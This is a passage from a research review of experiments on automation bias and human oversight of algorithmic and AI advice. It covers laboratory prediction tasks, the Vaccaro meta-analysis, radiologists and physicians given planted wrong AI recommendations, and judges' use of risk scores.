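Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this unevenness "selective adherence": following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the group of the person it concerns. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave equivalent advice, even when other information cast doubt on that advice. In the second, with 904 people, the result was the same, and participants were also more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

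The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because it used a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group of civil servants tested before the scandal.

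In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions using recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

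This finding matters for Article 14 of the AI Act because the participants worked in the occupations it will affect, rather than being students. Their failure to catch discrimination may be due less to a lack of diligence than to the difficulty of seeing it in a single file. Replacing the system improved fairness more than having a person check it did.

### Predicting exam results with and without a human in the loop

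In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, just over half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, to predict American pupils' percentile scores in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as family background and favourite subject. They could get a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers matched the two sources' predictions to within two percentiles and told participants that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

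One group had to submit the prediction unchanged, while the other group, the humans in the loop, could change it first. The first group chose the model over the other person 66 per cent of the time, and the second did so about 73 per cent of the time. Being able to change the prediction thus made people more willing to use the model, but it also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

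That loss is small, at 0.6 of a percentile, but it came from the participants' own changes to the predictions. They changed 63 per cent of them, and the average change was 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged predictions as zero. In this experiment, they would have done better by accepting every prediction unchanged.

They also changed the least accurate predictions less often and by smaller amounts. They changed 60 per cent of predictions that were at least 26 percentiles out, compared with 64 per cent of those with smaller errors. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people fail to act as an "emergency brake".

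This seems a little unfair to the participants. A prediction was badly wrong when a pupil did much better or worse than the profile suggested, and the participants had only that profile to go on. They were like a loan officer who has the model's summary of an applicant but no payslip. A better test of whether people catch serious errors would give them some sign that the advice was wrong. The flight experiment did this, and the students still followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions.

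In a summary for an Oxford law blog, Sele and Chugunova say that the balance between greater use and lower accuracy will depend on how reliable the system is, how expert the person is, and whether the person can understand the information the system used. When asked how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), their participants gave an average answer of 75.

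### When people avoid algorithms and when they prefer them

The Swiss participants' liking for the model seems to contradict a paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), which introduced the term "algorithm aversion". They found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided using it, even though it forecast better than the human alternative. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite and called it "algorithm appreciation". In one of their experiments, 88 per cent of participants chose an algorithm's advice over another person's.

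The results conflict less than their names suggest. In the 2015 experiments, seeing the algorithm err put people off it. Participants who had not seen its results were indifferent or preferred it. The Swiss participants knew that the model was often wrong, but they got no feedback, so they never saw it fail on a particular pupil. An average error of 15 to 20 percentiles is easier to forgive than one absurd prediction about a pupil whose result you have just seen.

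The results also depend on the alternative people are offered. People tend to give advice less weight than their own opinion, whoever it comes from, so an experiment that asks them to choose between an algorithm and their own forecast also measures their confidence in themselves. Logg and her colleagues, in the experiment above, and Sele and Chugunova removed most of this effect by offering a choice between an algorithm and another person. The algorithm in Logg's experiment was also almost perfect, which may explain why it was more popular than the Swiss one.

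In a later paper (2018), Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A bank might therefore let officers change the model's interest rate by a quarter of a point, because officers who can do that may stop ignoring the model. Even if their corrections are worthless, this could be better than having them decide without the model.

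However, people who choose an algorithm don't necessarily follow it. The Swiss participants preferred the model but changed most of the predictions they received. When they changed a prediction, they moved the model's by slightly less than the other person's, though the two were nearly identical. Someone can thus interfere too often with good advice and still correct bad advice too little, so asking whether people in general trust algorithms too much or too little doesn't help much.

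### Explanations

Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether people catch more of an AI system's errors when it explains its recommendations, as many developers hope. The system was about as accurate as the participants, and the tasks included judging whether a review was positive or negative and answering questions from a law school admission test. People working with the system did better than people or the system alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

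In terms of the error formula, the explanations lowered both the share of right answers that people spoiled and the share of wrong answers that they corrected. They made people less willing to object but barely changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This can happen if people treat an explanation as a sign of competence and don't check it. The officer who reads "declined because of unpaid debts" may find the reason convincing, even though the debts belong to another man with the same name.

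Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed that explanations can help people check an AI's advice. In five studies, 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI that suggested the way out. The researchers assumed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, and varied both. People followed wrong suggestions less often when an explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze, and when a correct answer paid more.

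A bank can aim to give its officers explanations they can check quickly. Suppose the screen shows that the model read a salary of £3,000 on page 2 of the payslip. The officer can check that in a few seconds, and if the payslip shows £300, she has found an error. If the screen instead shows the weight the model gave each of 40 variables, checking them would take longer than judging the application from scratch, so she probably won't.

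### Cognitive forcing and its costs

Cognitive forcing makes reviewers think before they rely on the system. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that many explanations also aim to make people reflect more on a recommendation. But an explanation only gives people an opportunity to think, which they can skip.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 participants choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in a meal, with recommendations from an automated system. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the system's, while others had to wait for its recommendation or ask for it. These procedures reduced overreliance on wrong recommendations more than ordinary explanations did.

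Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an employer who buys reviewing software based on user satisfaction would probably reject the design that catches the most errors. Most of the benefit from these designs went to people who scored high on a standard questionnaire about enjoying mental effort.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested more directly whether the timing of automated support matters. In two experiments, participants judged defendants accused of various crimes with support from a supposed AI system, which was sometimes wrong. Wrong support reduced their accuracy more when they received it before making their own judgement than when they received it afterwards. This would be expected if people check a machine's judgement better when they form their own independently.

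The procedure's main drawback for an employer is the time it takes. If an officer has 60 files a day and needs five minutes to reach her own view of each, the bank must pay for five hours of work before she looks at any recommendations. Introducing the model would otherwise have saved most of that time. The procedure may also lead officers to reject correct recommendations, because people who have committed to an answer can be reluctant to give it up.

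### What the experiments show when combined

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone made the largest attempt to combine such results in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They included 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

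| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

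AI helped people, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference between the third and fourth rows is the most useful result for anyone deciding whether to keep a reviewer. When people were better than the AI, combining the two produced better results than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same screen, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent.

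A person with an AI's advice can do better than she would alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Suppose that a person and an AI each judge 100 hotel reviews and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right about 40 of the reviews and both wrong about 12. They will disagree about the other 48, where the AI will be right 33 times and the person 15. She gets 55 reviews right if she always keeps her own answer and 73 if she always accepts the AI's. To reach the 69 that people actually scored with the AI's help, she has to choose the right answer in 29 of the 48 disagreements, or 60 per cent. That is much better than always keeping her own answer, but she would be right in 33, or 69 per cent, if she always accepted the AI's.

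In the bird task, people are more accurate than the automated advice to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Another possible explanation is that people stick to their own answers too much in every task, which does little harm when those answers are usually right. But stubbornness alone could not have raised the score from 81 to 90, so these participants must also have recognised good advice fairly often.

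The loss is relative to the AI working alone. Compared with people working alone, the gain was larger where the AI was the stronger party (*g* = 0.74). As a model improves, people who use it therefore appear to make better decisions, but they improve less than the model does on its own. Wilson and colleagues seem to misread the result when they infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes.

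Across the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed, neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. This fits the mixed results on explanations, since some designs may help even when the average effect is not significant. Results varied greatly between experiments, and there were too few to test whether explanations work only in some settings.

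The comparison with people alone showed signs of publication bias in favour of studies where AI helped, so the 0.64 is probably too high. There were no such signs for the −0.23. MIT Sloan (2024) said in its press release that human-AI teams showed much potential in creative tasks, but that claim rests on 34 results whose average effect could be zero. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, as one would to use their different strengths. The average effect in those three was also positive but too uncertain to rely on.

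The search ended in June 2023, so few of the experiments can have used chatbots like those people now use at work. The 2025 experiment on detecting lies fits the pattern, since people who saw the strong model's predictions did worse than the model alone. Progress in AI is also discouraging for reviewers, because each time a new model overtakes people at a task, that task moves from the row of the table where combining people and models helped to the row where it hurt.

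### How far the laboratory resembles work

Experience has not solved the problem where researchers have tested professionals. Pilots made the same kinds of error as students, security officers raised their thresholds as much as novices, and recruiters followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. A loan officer with ten years' experience might still do better than a student in Zurich who has no particular insight into an American teenager's maths, but experts may also be too slow to accept good advice. Sele and Chugunova, citing Logg and colleagues, suggest that experts would have relied less on the recommendations than the participants in their own experiment did, which could have made the results worse.

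Professionals often have information that the system lacks. Many experiments give the person and the system exactly the same facts, so they will underestimate what such a reviewer can add. The system can also have information that the reviewer lacks, as when a model uses hundreds of variables and the reviewer sees only five.

The error rates in these experiments are artificially high, which probably makes reviewers seem better at catching errors than they would be in practice. The flight aid failed on 12 events out of 100, whereas a bank's model might make a particular kind of mistake once in several thousand files. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of people playing an airport security game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but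 only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Few experiments on automated advice could include errors that rare, because each participant would need to review thousands of cases to see one.

The stakes in Sele and Chugunova's experiment were low. Participants could earn a bonus of up to 15 Swiss francs, depending on the accuracy of one randomly chosen prediction, and earned about six on average. The maze studies suggest that people check more carefully when accuracy is rewarded, so serious consequences might make reviewers better. But consequences at work seldom depend on accuracy alone. If a loan goes bad, the loan officer might face questions only if she overrode the model. An experiment that pays for correct answers leaves out this reason to agree with the model.

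The sessions were also short. An hour in a simulator or 20 predictions on a screen can't show how people check a model after a year in which it has nearly always been right. Faas and colleagues point out that overseeing AI requires long periods of monitoring, and that the work can become monotonous and remote from the skills people trained for. But experience might make people better at checking, since an officer who uses the same model every day could learn where it tends to fail, if somebody tells her about its errors.

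Another limit is that most of the experiments score every mistake equally. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person who lowers average accuracy could still be worth keeping in radiology or bail decisions if she prevents some of the rare errors that do the most damage. To test that, researchers would have to make some errors much worse than others and see whether people catch more of those. The Swiss participants did not catch more of the large errors, but nothing on their screens showed which errors were large.

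## Experiments with doctors given wrong AI advice

Doctors often follow wrong advice from an AI system, even when they have long experience or have taken a course in using such systems. They also reject correct advice, sometimes in the same experiment. In one study, though, critical-care physicians improved on a model's poor recommendations by adapting them. Researchers usually planted the errors, as in the laboratory studies, but here the reviewers had medical training and the tasks were closer to their own work.

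### How far experience protects a reviewer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each scan. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

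| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of those scans wrong.

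A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have rated 28 of the last 40 mammograms correctly. If the averages in the table apply to those 40, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 25 correctly and the very experienced ones between 28 and 29. The very experienced group corrected 45.5 per cent of the system's errors and spoiled 17.7 per cent of its correct suggestions. By the error formula, their break-even error rate was 28 per cent, just below the system's actual 30, so their review improved accuracy only slightly even with a system this inaccurate.

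All the radiologists saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have rated the 12 scans correctly without them. Some wrong ratings also do more harm than others. Confusing "no finding" with "benign finding" changes nothing for the woman, but confusing "probably benign" with "suspicious" can change whether she has a biopsy.

Trainees show a similar pattern. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents judged breast scans alongside an estimate of cancer risk from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They chose the right next step for the patient in 84 per cent of the 150 assessments where the estimate was correct, and in 67 per cent of the 150 where it was deliberately wrong. The wrong estimates made residents early in their training less accurate, while advanced residents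 stayed about as accurate as before.

Both experiments tested for commission errors, but radiologists make omission errors too. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI had missed cancers, the share of them that the median reader found fell from 71 per cent to 39 per cent. The radiologists looked at those cancers less often and for less time. Some of the errors therefore arose before the radiologists had any evidence to weigh, and telling them to think harder about what they saw would not have prevented those errors.

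### Noticing that a system has gone wrong

Schlicker and colleagues designed their experiment on heart sounds to test whether a doctor who misses single errors would still notice, after enough of them, that a system had stopped working. Their 48 participants classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but wrote its recommendations themselves and made 90 per cent of them correct in the first block, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign of failure.

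Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said it had got worse.

All the recommendations in the last block were wrong, and on average the participants rejected more than half of them. But each recording had only two possible classifications, so random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent.

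Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the system's recommendation. These unaided answers did not get significantly worse from block to block, so the doctors' hearing was not the problem. From the second block on, answers given with the system's help were worse than the unaided ones, which means the doctors who answered first gave up correct answers after seeing wrong recommendations.

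Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants began to doubt themselves before they doubted the system. Their confidence in their own first answers had dropped significantly by the third block, while their trust in the system dropped significantly only by the fourth. Someone who has read that a system is 96 per cent accurate and keeps disagreeing with it would naturally conclude that she is the one making mistakes. A hospital that introduces a system by quoting its accuracy may therefore make it harder for staff to notice when the system is no longer that accurate.

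Final-year medical students made up 37.5 per cent of the participants, and nearly half of all participants reported no professional experience. That weakens the comparison with practising doctors, although experience did not affect the results. The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline, and nobody can separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the wrong advice in the last block. A real malfunction might be subtler and so harder to spot.

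These participants could judge the system only by the recordings. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors decided whether to give each patient a new drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The experiments recruited 105 and 118 people, all of whom said they worked as doctors. Each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

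In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label. The doctors gave it to 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56 per cent of the others, so they withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 patients without that label. They then rated how well the drug worked on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest.

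In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at about 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both.

The AI's labels explain only part of that mistake. They account for the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients, but the doctors also believed that the useless drug worked for patients the AI had called less sensitive. Even without AI, people often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway.

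Following the labels also kept the doctors from seeing evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, a typical doctor treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and so saw only three go without the drug, too few to learn how such patients do untreated. The bank similarly gets little evidence about whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid.

Vinas and colleagues accept that the doctors' deference may have been reasonable. The disease was invented, so the doctors had no knowledge of their own to check the classification against, and nobody told them that the system was untested. The experiments also didn't test labels from a human specialist, so they don't show that doctors trust an AI system more than they would a colleague. But medical training didn't protect the doctors from the mistakes that members of the public had made in the group's earlier experiments.

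### Turning poor advice into better treatment

Critical-care physicians did much better in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A real model produced the advice, including its mistakes.

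The researchers first tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments the patients' own doctors had chosen. The model lost this advantage in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, and in those for whom very different treatments all looked plausible. A hospital that looked only at the overall result would have missed that the model was least reliable for the patients with whom doctors most wanted help.

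In the experiment, 228 US physicians each chose treatments for four to six complex cases based on real patients. They had 14 to 16 plans to choose from, and a panel of five specialists had rated each one beforehand. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice, except on one randomly chosen case, where they saw none.

| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal plan | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
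|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal plan far more often than they would have if they had always followed it. When the recommendation was poor, many of them chose a neighbouring plan, for instance by accepting the recommended fluids but changing the vasopressors. These plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further from the advice. Seven physicians, five of whom had seen the single recommendation, wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

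The physicians were still too ready to accept the advice unchanged. They chose exactly the recommended plan in 27 per cent of decisions, compared with 8 per cent for unaided physicians, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. The difference between 56.3 per cent and the unaided 47.1 per cent was also not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that physicians can resist weak advice, but it doesn't establish that the advice helped them.

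The result fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that combinations of people and AI do best when the person is the stronger of the two. The task may also have helped, because a doctor choosing among 16 plans can take part of the advice, while one who must call a heart sound normal or abnormal can only agree with the system or contradict it. A study that recorded only whether doctors followed the model would have counted many of these good decisions as rejections of its advice.

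### Doctors who reject correct advice

Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Severe cases are often fatal if untreated. Cardiologists diagnose it from an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. They usually recognise a severe case when the pressure difference across the valve is high, but they often miss "low-gradient" cases, in which the valve is just as narrow but the pressure difference is smaller.

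In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists at a hospital in Arkansas read 200 echocardiograms both with and without an AI system. An expert panel had classified 100 of the scans as showing severe aortic stenosis, and the system flagged all 100. The cardiologists identified 79 per cent of the severe cases without the system and 84 per cent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even with the system, they missed about 16 of the 100 cases it had correctly flagged.

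Most of the misses were low-gradient cases, where the doctors needed the AI system most. The share of these cases they identified rose only from 66 to 72 per cent with its help. They took about 24 per cent less time per scan with the system, four and a half minutes instead of six. They also made better decisions about which patients to send for further tests, so other doctors might have caught some of the missed cases later.

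The cardiologists had some reason for caution, because the system also flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases. The study's design also contributed to the system's perfect score on severe cases. The software automatically applies guideline thresholds, including a valve opening of one square centimetre or less, and the researchers used that same threshold to define low-gradient severe cases. Playford and colleagues suggest that the cardiologists lacked trust in the system and were set in their reporting habits, but the study did not measure either. The software's maker sponsored the study and employs or pays consulting fees to three of the five authors. The improvement became significant when the researchers left out the one cardiologist whose accuracy had fallen, but a result that depends on dropping a participant after seeing the data is weak evidence.

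Doctors working with chatbots have also failed to benefit from a model's ability. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that the model alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians had to write their own questions to the model, so some may never have seen its best answers, rather than seeing and rejecting them.

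In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists the AI's predictions directly. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy, but seeing the patient's medical history did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same scan. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI rather than both.

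The same doctor can both follow bad advice and ignore good advice. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, participants scored 81 per cent with a system that was 90 per cent accurate, so they were already overruling correct recommendations. A hospital that told them to be more sceptical would probably have led them to overrule even more correct recommendations.

### Training, order of presentation and confidence signals

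The most popular remedy is to teach doctors about the system's weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published by Qazi and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2026, reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the recommendations as the model had produced them. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

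Physicians given AI recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with the errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes a scoring guide designed to detect uncritical acceptance of errors, and this might exaggerate the difference. But physicians given the errors also did worse on a simpler measure. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group.

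These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians given flawed advice got the diagnosis right in about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors. So they usually reached the right answer despite the advice, though far less often than the other group. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, only about 70 per cent of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT, so the errors must have lowered accuracy more among those who read them than across the whole group.

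The trial shows that the training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, but it can't show whether training helps, because everyone had taken the course. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a university talk about this research, credits an AI-literacy programme with raising diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points in an earlier trial. Physicians could achieve a gain that large by making better use of correct answers, without catching any more wrong ones. The announcement also says that wrong advice lowered accuracy relative to "unassisted physicians", but the comparison group had ChatGPT's sound advice. The trial therefore doesn't show that physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done with none.

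Another remedy is to make doctors commit to an answer before they see the system's. This form of cognitive forcing had helped volunteers in the laboratory, but in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, participants who answered first were no more accurate overall than those who saw the recommendation first. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, those who answered first scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the others.

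With 24 people in each group, that difference could partly be chance, so it doesn't establish that answering first does harm. Answering first only helps people who then stand by a correct answer. These participants rated their skill at listening to heart sounds at 3 out of 5 on average, and their confidence fell as the experiment went on. People who feel surer of their first answer, or who can point to a fact in the file that supports it, might benefit more. Answering first may also keep doctors in practice, as Schlicker and colleagues point out, which could justify the extra time even if they catch no more errors in the short run.

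A third approach is to tell the doctor which recommendations to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a trial with 72 trained physicians, described in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The six cases again came with recommendations from ChatGPT, this time a newer version, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors for all the physicians. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. To produce each numerical rating, the researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families.

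The physicians with these signals scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The true benefit could therefore range from trivial to about as large as the loss in the earlier trial. The physicians saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown.

The researchers call the signals a nudge, but the traffic light also gave physicians new information, in effect a second opinion from three other models. Signal detection theory would predict a better result from such information than from a general warning. The signal can fail, however, if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT. They had a good chance of detecting an error that a researcher had inserted into ChatGPT's answer. If ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own because a disease is rare in medical texts, models trained on similar texts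 may well make it too, and the physician will then see a reassuring light beside a wrong diagnosis.

Designers have also tried making advice less forceful. Sivaraman and colleagues expected that offering several options, or only options to avoid, would leave physicians more room to reason for themselves. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw only options to avoid. Some who received several options found them confusing, and one wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A single recommendation may have been easier to argue with because it took less effort to understand.

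In a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the mammogram experiment, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The trial of confidence signals gives the first idea some support. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots feel accountable made no significant difference. So far, confidence signals are the only one of these remedies shown to help doctors more than the same flawed advice alone, in one small trial with a control group.

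### What planted errors and written cases leave out

The errors planted in these experiments were much more frequent than a hospital would tolerate. The advice was wrong on 30 per cent of the mammograms in the main set, half of the written cases and every heart sound in the last block. If the very experienced radiologists reviewed 1,000 scans from a system with a 5 per cent error rate and behaved as they did in the experiment, they would correct about 23 of its 50 errors and replace about 168 of its correct suggestions with wrong ones. Both numbers would probably fall once they knew how good the system was, but the experiment can't show by how much.

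A researcher also decides which cases get wrong advice, and may choose easy ones. A real model is more likely to fail on hard cases, where the doctor is likely to fail too. Planted errors may therefore coincide less often with the doctor's own mistakes, which can make her look like a better safeguard than she would be in practice. But a real error sometimes has a visible cause, such as a blurred image, that would alert a doctor. The sepsis study avoids the problem of planted errors by using a real model's advice on cases that were hard for everyone, which makes its fairly encouraging result more valuable.

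Written cases leave out most of what a doctor can do about her doubts. On a ward, she can examine the patient again, order a blood test, ask a colleague or wait until the morning. A participant with six cases and 75 minutes can only reread the page. But whoever wrote the case has already decided which facts matter, while in practice a busy doctor with other patients waiting may never collect the fact that would have exposed the system's error. Experiments with written cases could therefore overstate or understate how often wrong advice misleads doctors in practice.

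Researchers have started to use more realistic settings. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. It tests a system that makes suggestions while the doctor is talking to a simulated patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a trial in real clinics, found no detectable sign in doctors' notes that the doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, though notes can't show whether they had checked them.

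The experiments measure doctors' diagnoses and treatment choices, not what happens to patients afterwards. A wrong rating might lead to a missed cancer, or to a second scan that corrects the mistake a week later. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right about the size of the effect, but its existence is harder to doubt. In experiments on mammograms, heart sounds and written diagnoses, with different systems and in different countries, doctors gave worse answers when the advice was wrong.

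## Deployed systems in courts, child welfare, policing and clinics

Studies of systems in everyday use show that some reviewers correct a system's errors, while many others make its decisions worse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff at a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania often departed from scores that a computer fault had made wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that nine in ten bail judges in a large American city did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Unlike laboratory experiments, these studies examined real decisions made at work, but the researchers had not planted the errors, so they needed other ways to tell a good override from a bad one.

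### Judging an override when an outcome is missing

The bank never learns whether the applicants its loan officer refused would have repaid, so it can't tell from its records whether her refusals made its lending safer. Suppose the model would have approved 800 applicants and the officer refused 100 of them. Of the 700 who got loans, 70 defaulted, or 10 per cent. If 30 of the 100 she refused would also have defaulted, the model alone would have had 100 defaults in 800 loans, or 12.5 per cent, so her refusals made lending safer. If all 100 would have repaid, the model's default rate would have been 8.75 per cent, and her refusals lost the bank good customers without preventing any defaults.

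Researchers often get round this by finding situations where chance, or something close to it, decides which judge hears a case or whether a score appears on the screen. The groups of cases should then be alike on average, so a difference in results probably comes from the judge or the score. It also helps to measure an outcome they can observe whatever the reviewer decided, such as a later hospital visit.

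### Judges in Virginia and Kentucky

Virginia gives judges a score for the risk that someone convicted of a felony will reoffend. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response but systematically departed from the recommendations. The score produced no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in imprisonment. Judges had been explicitly told that the score should lower the prison population, according to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson on the website of Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021). An earlier version of the paper reported that people with higher scores got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones, but that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

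Stevenson and Doleac could measure reoffending and imprisonment without knowing what would have happened in any one case under a different sentence, but these totals don't show which overrides were mistakes. Angelova and colleagues point out that the law allows sentencing judges to pursue several aims at once, while a score usually predicts only some of what they care about. A 19-year-old is statistically more likely to reoffend than a 50-year-old, but a judge who predicts that risk accurately may still give a shorter sentence than the score suggests because she sees youth as a reason for mercy.

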